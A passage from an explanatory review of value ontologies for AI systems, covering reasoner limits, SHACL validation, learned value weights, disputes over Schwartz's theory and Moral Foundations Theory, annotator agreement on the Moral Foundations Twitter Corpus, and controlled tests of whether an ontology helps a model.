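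### Which steps can a reasoner do?

In the uHelp example, a reasoner could do only a few of the steps that lead to a decision:

| Step | What would do it |
|---|---|
| Derive that p1 is part of what fairness means | Reasoner |
| Recognise the context from recorded facts about a community | Reasoner |
| Look up the properties that matter in that context | Query |
| Count requests, offers and tasks | The app's own code |
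| Convert the counts into degrees of satisfaction | Outside code |
| Average importance up the taxonomy | Outside code |
| Predict the effects of a new norm | Simulation |
| Combine importance and satisfaction into a score | Usually outside code |
| Compare two recorded scores | Reasoner with a SWRL rule |
| Put the chosen norm into force | The app's own code |

Osman and d'Inverno define a context by a set of properties, so an agent can recognise the context by checking that all of them hold. To average importance, they wrote their program in Prolog, a logic programming language that can do arithmetic and treats whatever it can't prove as false.

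Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that OWL and SWRL could not always aggregate numbers. This affected a calculation in each of the three models: estimating alignment from simulations, combining importance and satisfaction in a taxonomy, and working out how useful each value preference is. They also report calculating alignment automatically for Osman and d'Inverno's example taxonomies, which is consistent with the limit because a SWRL rule can multiply and add a fixed number of values. A rule for two properties would work for the example above, but a general rule would have to add up every property, and under the open-world assumption there may always be unrecorded properties.

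They also could not define some of the requirements for averaging, such as the requirement that raising the importance of a narrower concept must never lower the importance of the broader one. This requirement covers every possible set of inputs to a function, while OWL describes individual things and the classes they belong to.

### Why a reasoner can't rule out conflicts

The open-world assumption causes another difficulty in the park example. If someone has recorded that the two norms about dogs exclude each other, a rule can infer that a set containing both has a conflict. But the reasoner can't infer that the norms about leads and closing times are compatible just because the data contain no conflict between them. The set might also contain a third norm missing from the data.

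The ontology defines a set of norms as sound if it has no conflicts or redundancy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoner can't infer either condition, although it can help expose an unsound set that someone has wrongly entered as sound. Because the reasoner can't confirm soundness, an agent that waited for such proof would never adopt any norms.

Someone could fill the gap by stating which norms are compatible and that the list of norms is complete. That is easy with three norms, which form three pairs, but 100 norms form 4,950 pairs. Adding one more norm would then take 100 more statements.

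Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead suggest exploring SHACL, a standard language for checking whether graph data meet given conditions. SHACL assumes that all the relevant data are present, according to SERC, a systems engineering research centre. One condition could be that no set contains two norms recorded as excluding each other. The set with both dog norms would fail this check, and the set with leads and closing times would pass.

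SHACL would also help find gaps in a taxonomy. In uHelp, fair reward has no property that a program can measure, and a SHACL check would report that the property is missing. A reasoner would instead infer that an unnamed property exists, just as it infers an unnamed violation when a ValueNet pair lacks one. The report is more useful than that inference to an engineer who has to write the formula.

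But passing a check means only that the data contain no conflict. If someone forgot to record that two norms clash, an agent could adopt both. This may be acceptable for park rules, since visitors would soon complain, but it would be riskier for rules about medical treatment.

Checks can also give different results before and after a reasoner adds its inferences, because they can't detect a conflict that hasn't been inferred yet. How to combine checking and inference is still a research question. *On the interplay between validation and inference in SHACL* recommends studying which checks and inference rules each use case needs.

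A system using SHACL would still need outside code to simulate how people would respond to a tax, because neither SHACL nor SPARQL can do that. SPARQL queries can add and average numbers already stored in the graph, so they could calculate scores like the 0.475 for fairness.

### From written rules to learned weights

The 2024 paper on the VAE ontology left testing in a simulated or deployed system to future work. The same researchers have since published experiments on value-based decisions, but these rely on learned functions to measure and weigh values.

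Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the ontology in defining what a value is. They illustrate their own method with a driver who has to choose between two routes. Each route has a score for efficiency and one for sustainability, and this driver gives efficiency twice the weight:

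| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver chooses the motorway, although the city route is better for the value that matters more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. Measuring efficiency in half-hours instead of hours would double its scores and change the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would choose the city. A weight of 2 is therefore hard to interpret unless the ontology also records the unit.

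Their program learns the scores from comparisons between routes, and the weights from the routes that simulated drivers choose. On a road network inspired by Shanghai's, with three values, it correctly predicted at least 95% of preferences between routes. It was less reliable at recovering the weights. One simulated driver ignored the first value and gave the third twice the weight of the second (0, 0.33 and 0.67), but the program learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Anyone who used these to explain the driver's choices would wrongly conclude that the driver cared somewhat about the first value and almost equally about the other two.

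The earlier *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) analysed real choices between train journeys by people in Switzerland, using time, cost and comfort as the values. A model that ignored these values and learned only from the choices matched 96% of them on average. A model that first learned what each value meant and then learned a single set of weights matched 75%. The study's own method, which learns meanings and weights together and sorts people into groups, improved on the 75%. Business travellers tended to put time first, while shoppers preferred cheaper journeys.

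In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the grouping to sequences of actions. Their program learns a separate way of acting for each group, and they test it in simulated problems.

These methods could supply some of the numbers that the VAE ontology needs, such as how far a journey satisfies sustainability. The ontology could record whose weights they are and in which context they apply, which would be useful for the driver, whose priorities might change when entering a crowded neighbourhood. In their 2026 study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list context-dependent weights and Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomies among the additions they want to explore.

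## Can one ontology hold rival theories and cultures?

A learned set of weights describes one driver, and nobody expects it to fit another. The classes in an ontology are different, because everyone who uses ValueNet gets the same Sanctity and the same Security. A critic could object to this in three steps:

1. A reasoner can't derive anything until someone has fixed the categories.
2. The categories in value ontologies come from psychological theories, and psychologists dispute these theories.
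3. Whatever the reasoner derives therefore depends on one side of a dispute, although it looks like a matter of logic.

The first step is true of every ontology, including one of physical objects such as screws. The strength of the objection depends on the second step and on whether psychologists disagree about details or about whether the categories exist at all.

### How secure are the two theories?

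De Giorgis and colleagues mention the criticism that Schwartz's theory is top-down, because Schwartz first decided how many values there are and how they relate, and then tested this. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that ratings of values have a very similar structure in more than 80 countries, and that a person's country explains on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals. This is good evidence that the values on the list relate to one another as Schwartz predicts. It is weaker evidence that people would divide up their values the same way on their own, because they mostly rate items that researchers give them.

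Schwartz's circle describes the values of individuals. He has a separate theory for whole cultures, and *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* lists its seven values as intellectual autonomy, affective autonomy, embeddedness, egalitarianism, hierarchy, harmony and mastery. Someone who ran a value detector on thousands of Brazilian posts and added up the labels would be describing a culture with categories that Schwartz designed for individuals.

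Moral Foundations Theory has more serious critics, many of whom object to its questionnaire. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* groups their complaints into three. They say that answers to questions about the same foundation don't agree closely enough, that the five-foundation model fits the data poorly, and that response patterns differ too much between populations for their scores to be compared. In the paper's Dutch data, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was below .53 for every foundation on the short questionnaire. Researchers usually want at least .7, though short scales tend to score low.

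The problems are worse across cultures. According to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Iurino and Saucier found in 2020 that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not converge well across 27 countries. *Remapping the foundations of morality* cites evidence that people's scores on the moral foundations help predict how they vote, but it also cites a meta-analysis in which those scores barely correlated with political orientation in Black samples.

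None of this refutes the classes in ValueNet, because a questionnaire can measure a real distinction badly. Graham and colleagues have since revised parts of the theory and developed new measures. But using the labels to compare populations relies on the part of the theory with the weakest support.

A deeper dispute is about which foundations exist. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, they say that conservatives see sex and religion as sources of harm, so explaining their views doesn't require a separate purity mechanism. They mention a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it was harmful. If Gray and his colleagues are right, Sanctity, or purity, should not be a separate foundation.

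The theory's developers replied on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that harm is central to morality but not all of it. They also said that Gray attacks a version of their theory they don't hold, in which each foundation is a sealed mental module with only yes-or-no outputs. *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism* (Graham, Atari and colleagues, 2023) argues that evidence on how people moralise self-control doesn't fit any theory that reduces morality to harm or fairness alone.

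Other psychologists have defended a role for purity or disgust in particular cases. Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) argue that purity matters more than harm when people judge suicide. Inbar and colleagues (2016) compared absolute opponents of genetically modified food with less absolute ones, and found that disgust had 2.7 times as much weight as perceived risk in predicting who was an absolute opponent.

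That result suggests that something besides perceived risk affects these judgements, but it doesn't show that this other factor is purity. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, participants rated violations of autonomy, such as harming another person, as more disgusting and more tainting to the soul than violations of purity. So the second step of the objection holds to different degrees for the two theories. Psychologists mostly argue about where to draw the lines on Schwartz's circle, but they disagree about whether purity, one of the moral foundations, exists at all.

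### Same meaning, different instances

To account for cultural differences, De Giorgis and Gangemi borrow a distinction from logic between a term's intension, which is its meaning, and its extension, which is everything it applies to. In their account of Moral Foundations Theory, the values are universal in intension, but their extension depends on culture. For instance, every culture has a notion of degradation, but cultures differ over which behaviour is degrading.

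ValueNet can accommodate both, because its description of a value can stay the same everywhere while the situations in the matching class vary.

Hanel and colleagues tested a similar idea with 23 values from Schwartz's longer list. In their first study, 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, described typical situations in which a value mattered. Countries differed less often than expected because answers varied so much within each country, but some differences were still large. For example, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned throwing rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of the Indians. The Indian answers were often hard to interpret, so the researchers left India out of the second study.

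In that study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students saw situations and behaviours, mostly taken from the first study, and chose which of six values each one promoted, or "don't know". Hanel and colleagues counted a match only if significantly more people chose the original value than any other option. Both groups matched 86 of 137 instances to the original value, including many that only people in the other country had mentioned often. For example, British students recognised saving water as a way of protecting the environment, although it came to mind more readily in Brazil.

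This supports the idea of shared meanings with local examples, at least for students in two countries. The test was fairly easy, because the five wrong values were picked at random and often had little to do with the instance. Even so, a few instances divided the groups sharply:

| Instance | Most common choice in Brazil | Most common choice in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
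| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| A good work-life balance | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |

Translation might explain some of this. But "not following the crowd" would cause a problem in ValueNet, where self-discipline belongs to conformity and freedom belongs to self-direction, in opposite quadrants of the circle. If someone entered the phrase as a trigger of freedom, a reasoner would give it an attitude of growth, even though most of the Brazilians had linked it to self-discipline, which ValueNet classes as self-protective.

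A separate list of triggers for each country would fix that entry, but much of the variation is within countries, so the lists would miss it. They would also treat some moral disagreements as differences in vocabulary. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less. Within Turkey, people who valued equality more were slightly less supportive of gender equality. A Turkish feminist would reject the claim that gender equality is not an instance of equality in Turkey.

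### A meal after a funeral

Purity is a harder test. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews, in which a son eats chicken shortly after his father's death. Brahmins in India condemned this, but people in Chicago did not.

If meanings are universal and instances local, both groups understand degradation, but the meal is an instance of it only for the Brahmins. The Brahmins also believed that the meal would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. On that belief, the son is harming his father, so the meal would be a case of Harm. The interviewees also talked about polluting the soul and defiling the body, so the interviews support either label.

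ValueNet allows one event to evoke several values, so it could record both labels for the meal. That is not enough, because Gray and colleagues deny that purity is a coherent category. They reviewed 158 papers that define moral purity and found about nine understandings of it, including chastity, self-control, avoiding germs and respect for God. Of the 158 definitions, 152 combined more than one of these, and about three quarters contrasted purity with harm. They conclude that psychologists have used the word for a mixed set of wrongs that have no obvious victim.

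Those counts make purity look somewhat worse than it is. Gray's team favours a rival theory and coded the definitions themselves, although they published all the definitions for others to check. They also counted a paper as contrasting purity with harm if it defined the two side by side, which any paper that lists the foundations is likely to do. Mixed definitions aren't unusual, since care covers both feeding a baby and comforting a friend. A study they cite provides better evidence. In it, Americans judged standard examples of purity violations to be less similar to one another than examples of harm or disloyalty. In other studies, ratings of impurity and harm correlated above .86, so participants barely separated the two, although such ratings may partly reflect how bad people think an act is overall.

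If Gray and colleagues are right, purity has no single meaning that could be universal. But the answer has a problem even if they are wrong. Suppose two people argue about gay marriage, and one says it degrades something sacred while the other says it doesn't. They may have the same general idea of degradation but disagree about whether gay marriage is an instance of it, and the answer doesn't settle that disagreement.

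Two people who disagree about whether recycling protects the environment can usually settle the question by measuring energy use and waste. The two people arguing about marriage have no test that both would accept. A definition of sanctity they could agree on would be too vague to decide the case.

Anyone building a detector must still decide whether to list gay marriage as a trigger of Degradation. If it is listed, the program will attach that label to announcements of gay weddings, much as it attached purity to a tweet because it mentioned Muslims. If it isn't, the program may find no trace of sanctity in a sermon that is mostly about sanctity. Gray and colleagues point out that people can condemn gay marriage because it violates God's will, damages society or hurts children. This suggests attaching the value to a person's argument rather than to the act. ValueNet can do this by recording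 a recognition, which has an agent, but not through the trigger list, whose entries have none.

### Three ways to store a disagreement

ValueNet puts rival theories in separate modules. In their description of the Moral Foundations module, De Giorgis and Damiano name the eight psychologists whose theory it formalises. The claim "the meal is degrading" therefore becomes "the meal counts as degradation in Moral Foundations Theory", which Gray could accept.

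A module for Gray's own theory would be easy to write, because Gray and colleagues define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, which is already a frame with two roles. The son would be the agent and his father the patient. The two modules would then classify the meal differently, but a reasoner would report no conflict, because neither module records that they are rival explanations of the same judgement. Someone could link the classes, but declaring Degradation a subclass of Harm would assume that Gray is right, and declaring them disjoint would rule out an act that is both.

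The general module isn't neutral either. ValueNet classifies every value as a social object, and a philosopher who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever any society believed would probably reject that. The same problem is more obvious in an earlier attempt to combine theories. *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (2019) represents choices based on the golden rule, utilitarianism and Moral Foundations Theory in a single OWL ontology, but its framework is the contested hypothesis that humans have an innate moral grammar.

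The Folk values module starts from everyday lists on the web instead of a theory. De Giorgis and Gangemi present it as a way to capture values that depend on culture and are therefore debatable. The recorded web addresses show where the values came from, but not why the two researchers later merged or classified them as they did. The lists also differ less from the main theories of values than the researchers suggest. They say those theories completely ignore certain values, including wisdom, but Hanel and colleagues took wisdom from Schwartz's list, where it comes under universalism. The module adds detail, but a few websites' lists of "core values" aren't good evidence of what any particular culture cares about.

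Ruskov and colleagues designed their graph for disagreement from the start. It belongs to VAST, a European project on how people have understood values in Greek tragedies, seventeenth-century works of natural philosophy, and fairy tales. The graph records who interpreted a work, what activity they were taking part in, which values they saw, and where and when this happened. If someone added Shweder's case, two of the entries might look like this in simplified form:

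```
meal after the funeral -- shows features of -- degradation
    who: interviewee A    where: India
meal after the funeral -- shows features of -- harm
    who: interviewee B    where: India
```

Neither entry contradicts the other, and a query could compare answers by age, education or nationality. The contributions come from experts who annotate texts and from questionnaires, social media polls, students' mind maps and games. In one game, players play Little Red Riding Hood, and the program infers their priorities from their choices. A questionnaire can also record how strongly someone agrees that a passage expresses a value, which a plain trigger can't record.

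Ruskov and colleagues criticise models like ValueNet for treating knowledge as settled, but their own graph still has fixed categories. Experts chose the initial vocabulary, starting from the official values of the European Union, and the core concepts are Schwartz's values. Ruskov and colleagues also assume that terms and concepts exist in all times and places, and that only the links between them are local, which is close to De Giorgis and Gangemi's answer. If a visitor's free-text answer doesn't match the vocabulary, the program stores it for researchers to read later but can't use it as a relation, so the most original answers are the most likely to be left out of the comparison. Unlabelled lines in a mind map all become "shows features of", even if the student drew one to mark a contrast.

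### Values for a telemedicine system

If experts' categories are the problem, one solution is to ask the people affected. Bednar and Winkler, in *Ontologies and Knowledge Bases*, tried something close to this at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. They studied a proposed online system in which a general practitioner records a patient's symptoms and refers the patient to a specialist recommended by other doctors. The system could improve health, but doctors might recommend their friends, and a doctor can't physically examine a patient through a screen.

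Thirty-five students of 14 nationalities worked in pairs to look for values at stake in the system, using the ethical theories of consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology as prompts. Bednar and Winkler then built an ontology with three main classes (core values, stakeholders and value dispositions) and turned the students' ideas into triples such as "patients appreciate high-quality medical service". When they couldn't decide whether security was a value or only an aspect of privacy, they allowed it to be both.

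The triples keep information that a list of values would lose, such as who a value matters to. They also give designers something specific to discuss, since "security" could mean encrypting medical records or installing a camera at the clinic door. But the students were imagining what patients and doctors would want, so the study demonstrates a way to record stakeholders' values but doesn't show what this system's stakeholders value.

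Writing the triples took a lot of interpretation. Two people independently coded part of the material, and 80% of their triples agreed, counting those that differed slightly in wording. The remaining 20% would have produced different graphs from the same student work. After the instructions were improved, one person coded everything and the other checked the logic of the results. Bednar and Winkler recognise that this kind of work gives researchers power over the people whose values they record, and argue that letting everyone inspect the graph reduces that power. Inspection would help more if each triple were linked to the student's original words, so that the student could object to the paraphrase.

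The four resources attach sources to different things, and different people decide on the categories:

| Resource | What the source is attached to | Who chose the categories |
|---|---|---|
| ValueNet's theory modules | A whole theory | Psychologists |
| Folk values | A value | Authors of web lists, then two researchers |
| VAST graph | A single interpretation | The project's experts |
| Vienna ontology | Mainly the stakeholder a value matters to | Researchers, from a method called Value-based Engineering |

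### Valuable to whom?

"Patients appreciate high-quality medical service" and "the referrals should be fair" also involve different senses of "value". *The Common Ontology of Value and Risk*, by Sales, Baião and colleagues, distinguishes three senses. Ethical value is the sense in which honesty is a value, exchange value is what people would pay for something, and use value is how well something serves a person's goals. The ontology covers only use value.

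In their account, a winter jacket has value because of the experiences it makes possible, such as staying warm on a hike. Its value depends on its weight, the weather and what the wearer wants. Each judgement, or value ascription, is a relation between an assessor and an object or experience. The ontology also identifies whose goals count, which need not be the assessor's. For example, a nurse could judge how useful a video consultation would be to a patient. Risk has the same structure but concerns uncertain events that would damage someone's goals. The owner of a wallet lying in the street would see it as at risk, while a thief would see it as an opportunity.

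With this structure, people can disagree without contradicting each other. Cigarettes are valuable to a smoker and worthless to a non-smoker, and both judgements are correct. Moral values are harder to treat this way, because most people who condemn a dictatorship think that its supporters are wrong, not only that it gets in the way of their own goals.

An example from Sales and colleagues shows why the two senses of "value" need separate classes. They argue that a suicide attacker's death creates value for his terrorist organisation because it serves the organisation's goals. This is unobjectionable as a statement about use value. But if someone merged their ontology with ValueNet and treated the two "value" classes as the same, a query for valuable actions could return the attack alongside acts of care.

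### What a recorded source can't decide

Recording sources greatly weakens the original objection. A reasoner's conclusion still depends on a disputed theory, but the graph can include the theory as a condition, and people who accept the theory can agree with people who reject it about what follows from it. Users can also leave out a theory they reject and see which labels disappear.

For some purposes, it is enough to record who holds which view. A museum guide built on the VAST graph could show visitors how schoolchildren and classicists interpret Antigone's defiance of the king without indicating who is right. But the telemedicine system must either allow or block a referral, even if patients think it unfair that doctors recommend their friends and doctors think it reasonable to recommend colleagues they trust. A query can return both opinions and who holds them, but not a reason to follow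 one.

Counting opinions doesn't avoid the choice, because the number of entries in a graph depends on who took part. A project that works mainly with schools and museums will collect many opinions from students and few from people who never visit museums. Whoever runs the telemedicine system could give patients the final say, follow the majority or apply a particular theory of fairness, and each of these is a moral decision. They can record that decision in the graph under their own name, so that patients who disagree at least know who made it.

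## How should a value ontology be evaluated?

An evaluator can ask whether a value ontology is consistent, whether it covers its subject, whether its labels match human judgement, and whether it improves performance on a task. An ontology can do well on some of these and badly on others. If someone swapped the names Care and Harm throughout ValueNet, so that "murder" triggered Care, its consistency and coverage would stay the same, and only a comparison with human judgement would expose the mistake. An ontology could also match human judgement well but add nothing to a language model that already encodes the same information.

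### Consistency

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built the VAE ontology with NeOn, a method for developing networks of linked ontologies. These were their main steps:

1. They wrote the seven competency questions.
2. They looked for existing resources to reuse, and chose DOLCE, ODRL and ValueNet.
3. They designed a core module that ontologies of particular theories can build on.
4. They wrote it in OWL, with if-then rules in SWRL.
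5. They checked that it could represent every competency question, scanned it for design flaws with OOPS!, and tested its logic with Pellet.

OOPS!, the OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner, checks an ontology online against a catalogue of common mistakes, such as loops in the class hierarchy or missing declarations that classes are disjoint. Pellet, an OWL reasoner, can find contradictions. Neither can detect that someone put self-preservation under the wrong value, because the ontology is still valid OWL.

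Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report no inconsistencies, although the theories they added differ on whether to judge norms by their results or by the values they support. The ontology stores such claims as statements by agents, who can disagree without making it inconsistent, so this result is less impressive.

An ontology that rules out very little will usually pass a consistency check easily. A more informative check would be to enter 50 facts known to be false, such as a purely selfish act of self-transcendence, and count how many make the reasoner report a contradiction. If 40 of them produce no contradiction, the ontology is consistent mainly because it contains so few constraints.

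### Coverage

Competency questions test whether an ontology has the vocabulary to express an answer, not whether the answer is correct. For example, the VAE ontology can name the ratio of requests to offers of help as a property that matters for fairness in uHelp, so it would pass this test even though the formula for that ratio appears to be inverted.

Builders also write their own competency questions, so they are unlikely to include one that their ontology can't handle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues set a harder test by representing three theories that other researchers had published, but they chose the theories themselves and added classes whenever the core lacked something. An ontology tested this way can fail to cover only what OWL and SWRL can't express, such as some of the calculations. A more demanding test would be to freeze the core, give another team a theory published later,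 and count the classes they had to add.

### Do fewer axioms mean a better ontology?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also measured how concisely they had represented each theory, by dividing the number of axioms by the number of notions:

| Theory | Axioms | Notions | Axioms per notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montes and Sierra: norms judged by results | 800 | 8 | 100 |
| Osman and d'Inverno: value taxonomies | 734 | 14 | 52 |
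| Serramia and colleagues: norms judged by the values they support | 671 | 27 | 25 |

They interpret the falling ratio of axioms to notions as increasing conciseness, and credit it partly to better reuse of the core. But the number of axioms hardly changes, while the number of notions more than triples. If all three theories had used the average of 735 axioms, the ratios would still have been 92, 53 and 27.

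The ratio also depends on what counts as a notion. Montes and Sierra's theory uses six basic notions, including norm and agent, that come from the core and aren't among the eight counted. Including them would lower the ratio from 100 to 57 without changing any axioms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that most of the 800 axioms describe technical details of a worked example.

Even a well-defined ratio would be a poor measure of quality. For example, declaring ValueNet's two attitudes disjoint would add an axiom and make the ontology look less concise, but it would also let the reasoner detect the mistake of assigning both attitudes to patriotism.

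Total size is no better as a measure. The core of the VAE ontology has 1,575 axioms, but most of them come from DOLCE, an existing general-purpose ontology with 1,549 axioms. The ratios are still useful for estimating how much work it takes to add a theory.

### Human judgement by majority vote

Researchers need a set of correct labels to compare an ontology's labels with human judgement, but people often disagree about which labels are correct. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues describe in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* how they labelled the tweets later used to test the ValueNet detector. Each tweet had between three and eight annotators, and about 62% had three. The researchers trained the annotators repeatedly but told them not to suppress their own judgement for the sake of agreement.

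A label counts if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. Two annotators are enough whether the tweet has three or four, so a fourth annotator makes it easier for a label to count. If each annotator independently had a 20% chance of choosing "loyalty" for a tweet, the label would count 10% of the time with three annotators and 18% with four.

Ties are common. About 61% of the moral labels that counted for tweets with an even number of annotators had the support of exactly half of those annotators. A tie can also make a tweet both moral and non-moral, as with the tweet about the home run king. The ValueNet detector can't give both answers, because it labels a tweet non-moral only when it finds no triggers. Asprino and colleagues therefore removed "non-moral" from tweets that also had a moral label and repeated the experiment. This is a reasonable fix, but it settles every such tie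 in favour of the annotators who saw moral content.

The annotators were also an unusual group. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 of them, though later papers count 23. All were undergraduate research assistants, and ten of the 13 called themselves at least slightly liberal. They averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity on a scale from 0 to 5. So the standard for judging the detector's purity labels comes mostly from people who give purity little weight.

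### How high could a score be?

Hoover and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. PABAK is a version that adjusts for how rare a label is:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1
```

They consider agreement reasonably high after this adjustment. But most moral labels are rare, so two annotators can agree about a label on nearly every tweet just by not applying it.

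For example, purity in the tweets about All Lives Matter has a PABAK of .91, which means that pairs of annotators agreed 95.5% of the time. Its kappa is only .20, which implies that chance alone would have produced 94.4% agreement and that annotators used the label for about 2.9% of tweets. They disagreed on 4.5% of tweets. In half of those cases, or 2.25% of all tweets, the first annotator chose purity and the second didn't, which leaves about 0.65% for which both chose it. So when one annotator chose purity, another agreed only about 22% of the time (0.65 / 2.9).

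This is also roughly the F1 score that one annotator would get if another annotator's labels were the correct answers. The last column estimates it in the same way for other labels:

| Label and topic | Kappa | PABAK | Estimated F1 of one annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, Black Lives Matter | .64 | .87 | .68 |
| Degradation, #MeToo | .28 | .52 | .43 |
| Harm, 2016 US election | .30 | .76 | .37 |
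| Care, Baltimore protests | .33 | .88 | .36 |
| Purity, All Lives Matter | .20 | .91 | .22 |
| Authority, Baltimore protests | −.01 | .85 | .03 |

PABAK is almost the same for loyalty in the first row and authority in the last, even though annotators largely agreed about which tweets expressed loyalty and rarely agreed about which expressed authority. An F1 of .40 would be well below human level for loyalty but well above it for purity. The detector's .19 for purity therefore looks less bad than it did, although it was measured against the annotators' vote, on tweets from all seven topics.

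A vote among annotators cancels out some of their individual quirks, so a program can match the vote better than any one annotator does. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a statistical model to estimate both the correct labels and each annotator's reliability. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets that express a moral foundation and the accuracy on tweets that don't, so guessing gets 50%. On this corpus, the average annotator scored between 67% and 75%, depending on the foundation, while three large language models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 76% and 90%. Most of the difference arose because the average annotator missed about half of the moral content, while the language models missed between 7% and 29%.

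The estimated labels still come from the annotators, and the statistical model gives more weight to those who tend to agree with the others. If one student notices an allusion to purity that everyone else misses, the model will probably treat it as that student's error. But Skorski and Landowska also gave an independent expert some posts in which the language models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the language models in most cases.

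This lends some support to De Giorgis's argument that annotators might accept many of the extra labels his detector finds. Researchers could test this by showing people the extra labels mixed with random ones, without saying which are which. Without the random labels, a high acceptance rate might only mean that people are willing to see almost any value in a tweet.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

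Averaging makes sense if disagreements are mostly slips of attention. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, found medium to high disagreement on more than half of this corpus. Features of the text, including its complexity, emotional tone and irony, explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement. The study had no information about the annotators, whose views may account for part of the rest.

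Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning Moral Diversity* that annotators differ in consistent ways. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's choices. Its macro-F1 was .626 without information about the annotator, .668 with 69 extra numbers for the annotators' general tendencies to use each label, and .728 with a fuller model of each person. However, the fuller model was substantially worse at predicting the combined labels, which Ren and colleagues attribute partly to having it predict how people would label tweets on topics they had never worked on.

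An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a system should predict the annotators' vote or each annotator's individual judgment. ValueNet's trigger lists can't predict differences between individuals. For either choice, the evaluator should also report how well each annotator does on the same test. If the standard is the vote, the evaluator has to leave out each annotator's own vote when scoring that person, or the human scores will be too high.

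### A test with four conditions

A system might match human judgement perfectly without any help from its ontology. With full documents, Yeste and Rosso's smaller trained model gained almost as much from random entries about values as from relevant ones, so comparing a model with and without an ontology can't show whether the right links matter.

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) reports a question-answering example in which a language model scored 86.22 when given facts that matched the text and 86.15 when given randomly chosen facts. Matching the facts to the text therefore made almost no difference to the score.

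Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, got the opposite result when training agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Some agents used a knowledge graph to rule out pointless actions. The agents' learning score was .69 with the real graph, .39 with no graph, and .34 with a graph whose links Syed had shuffled, so the correct links clearly mattered. The same design would work for a value ontology, although this task has nothing to do with values.

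Suppose that researchers have 2,000 sentences labelled by people, not generated to fit the ontology, as in the sandra experiment. They run the same language model on them under four conditions: with no ontology, with the real one, with a shuffled one, and with plain-text definitions of the same length. These are three invented sets of results:

| Condition | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
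| No ontology | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Real ontology | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Shuffled ontology | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Definitions | 62% | 66% | 66% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would show the same gain of six percentage points in all three results. In result A, the correct links help more than definitions do. In result B, any text about values works equally well. In result C, the content has to be right, but a developer could get the same accuracy from a page of ordinary prose instead of an ontology.

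Shuffling should change which value a trigger belongs to and nothing else:

| Trigger | Real value | Shuffled value |
|---|---|---|
| murder | Harm | Fairness |
| defend | Care | Authority |
| democracy | Fairness | Harm |
| government | Authority | Care |

The shuffle keeps the number of triggers for each value the same. Otherwise, a value with many triggers in ValueNet, such as Power, might appear less often after the shuffle simply because it had fewer triggers. Syed ran a similar check with a simpler kind of agent, which scored .38 with the real graph, .26 without a graph, and .21 with a shuffled graph in which each item kept the same number of links. Researchers should also repeat the shuffle several times, because one shuffled version might be unusually good or bad by chance.

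The shuffled ontology can't replace the other controls, because wrong links can harm performance. Syed found that a corrupted graph often blocked actions an agent needed, such as picking up the key. Similarly, a shuffled value hierarchy used as a strict filter could delete correct labels. The real hierarchy would then look useful by comparison, even if it was no better than having none.

Someone who hasn't seen the test sentences should write the definitions, using the same theory as the ontology. If the writer knows how the annotators used a label and the ontology's builders didn't, the definitions will have an unfair advantage over the ontology.

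The test also needs enough sentences to distinguish a real difference from chance. In result A, the real ontology beats the definitions by four points, or 80 of 2,000 sentences. Suppose it is right on 150 sentences that the definitions get wrong, and wrong on 70 that they get right. The standard error of the difference is about √(150 + 70), or 15 sentences, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 200 sentences, the counts would be about 15 and 7. The difference of 8 would be less than twice its standard error of 4.7, so chance could explain it.

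### Testing explanations on people

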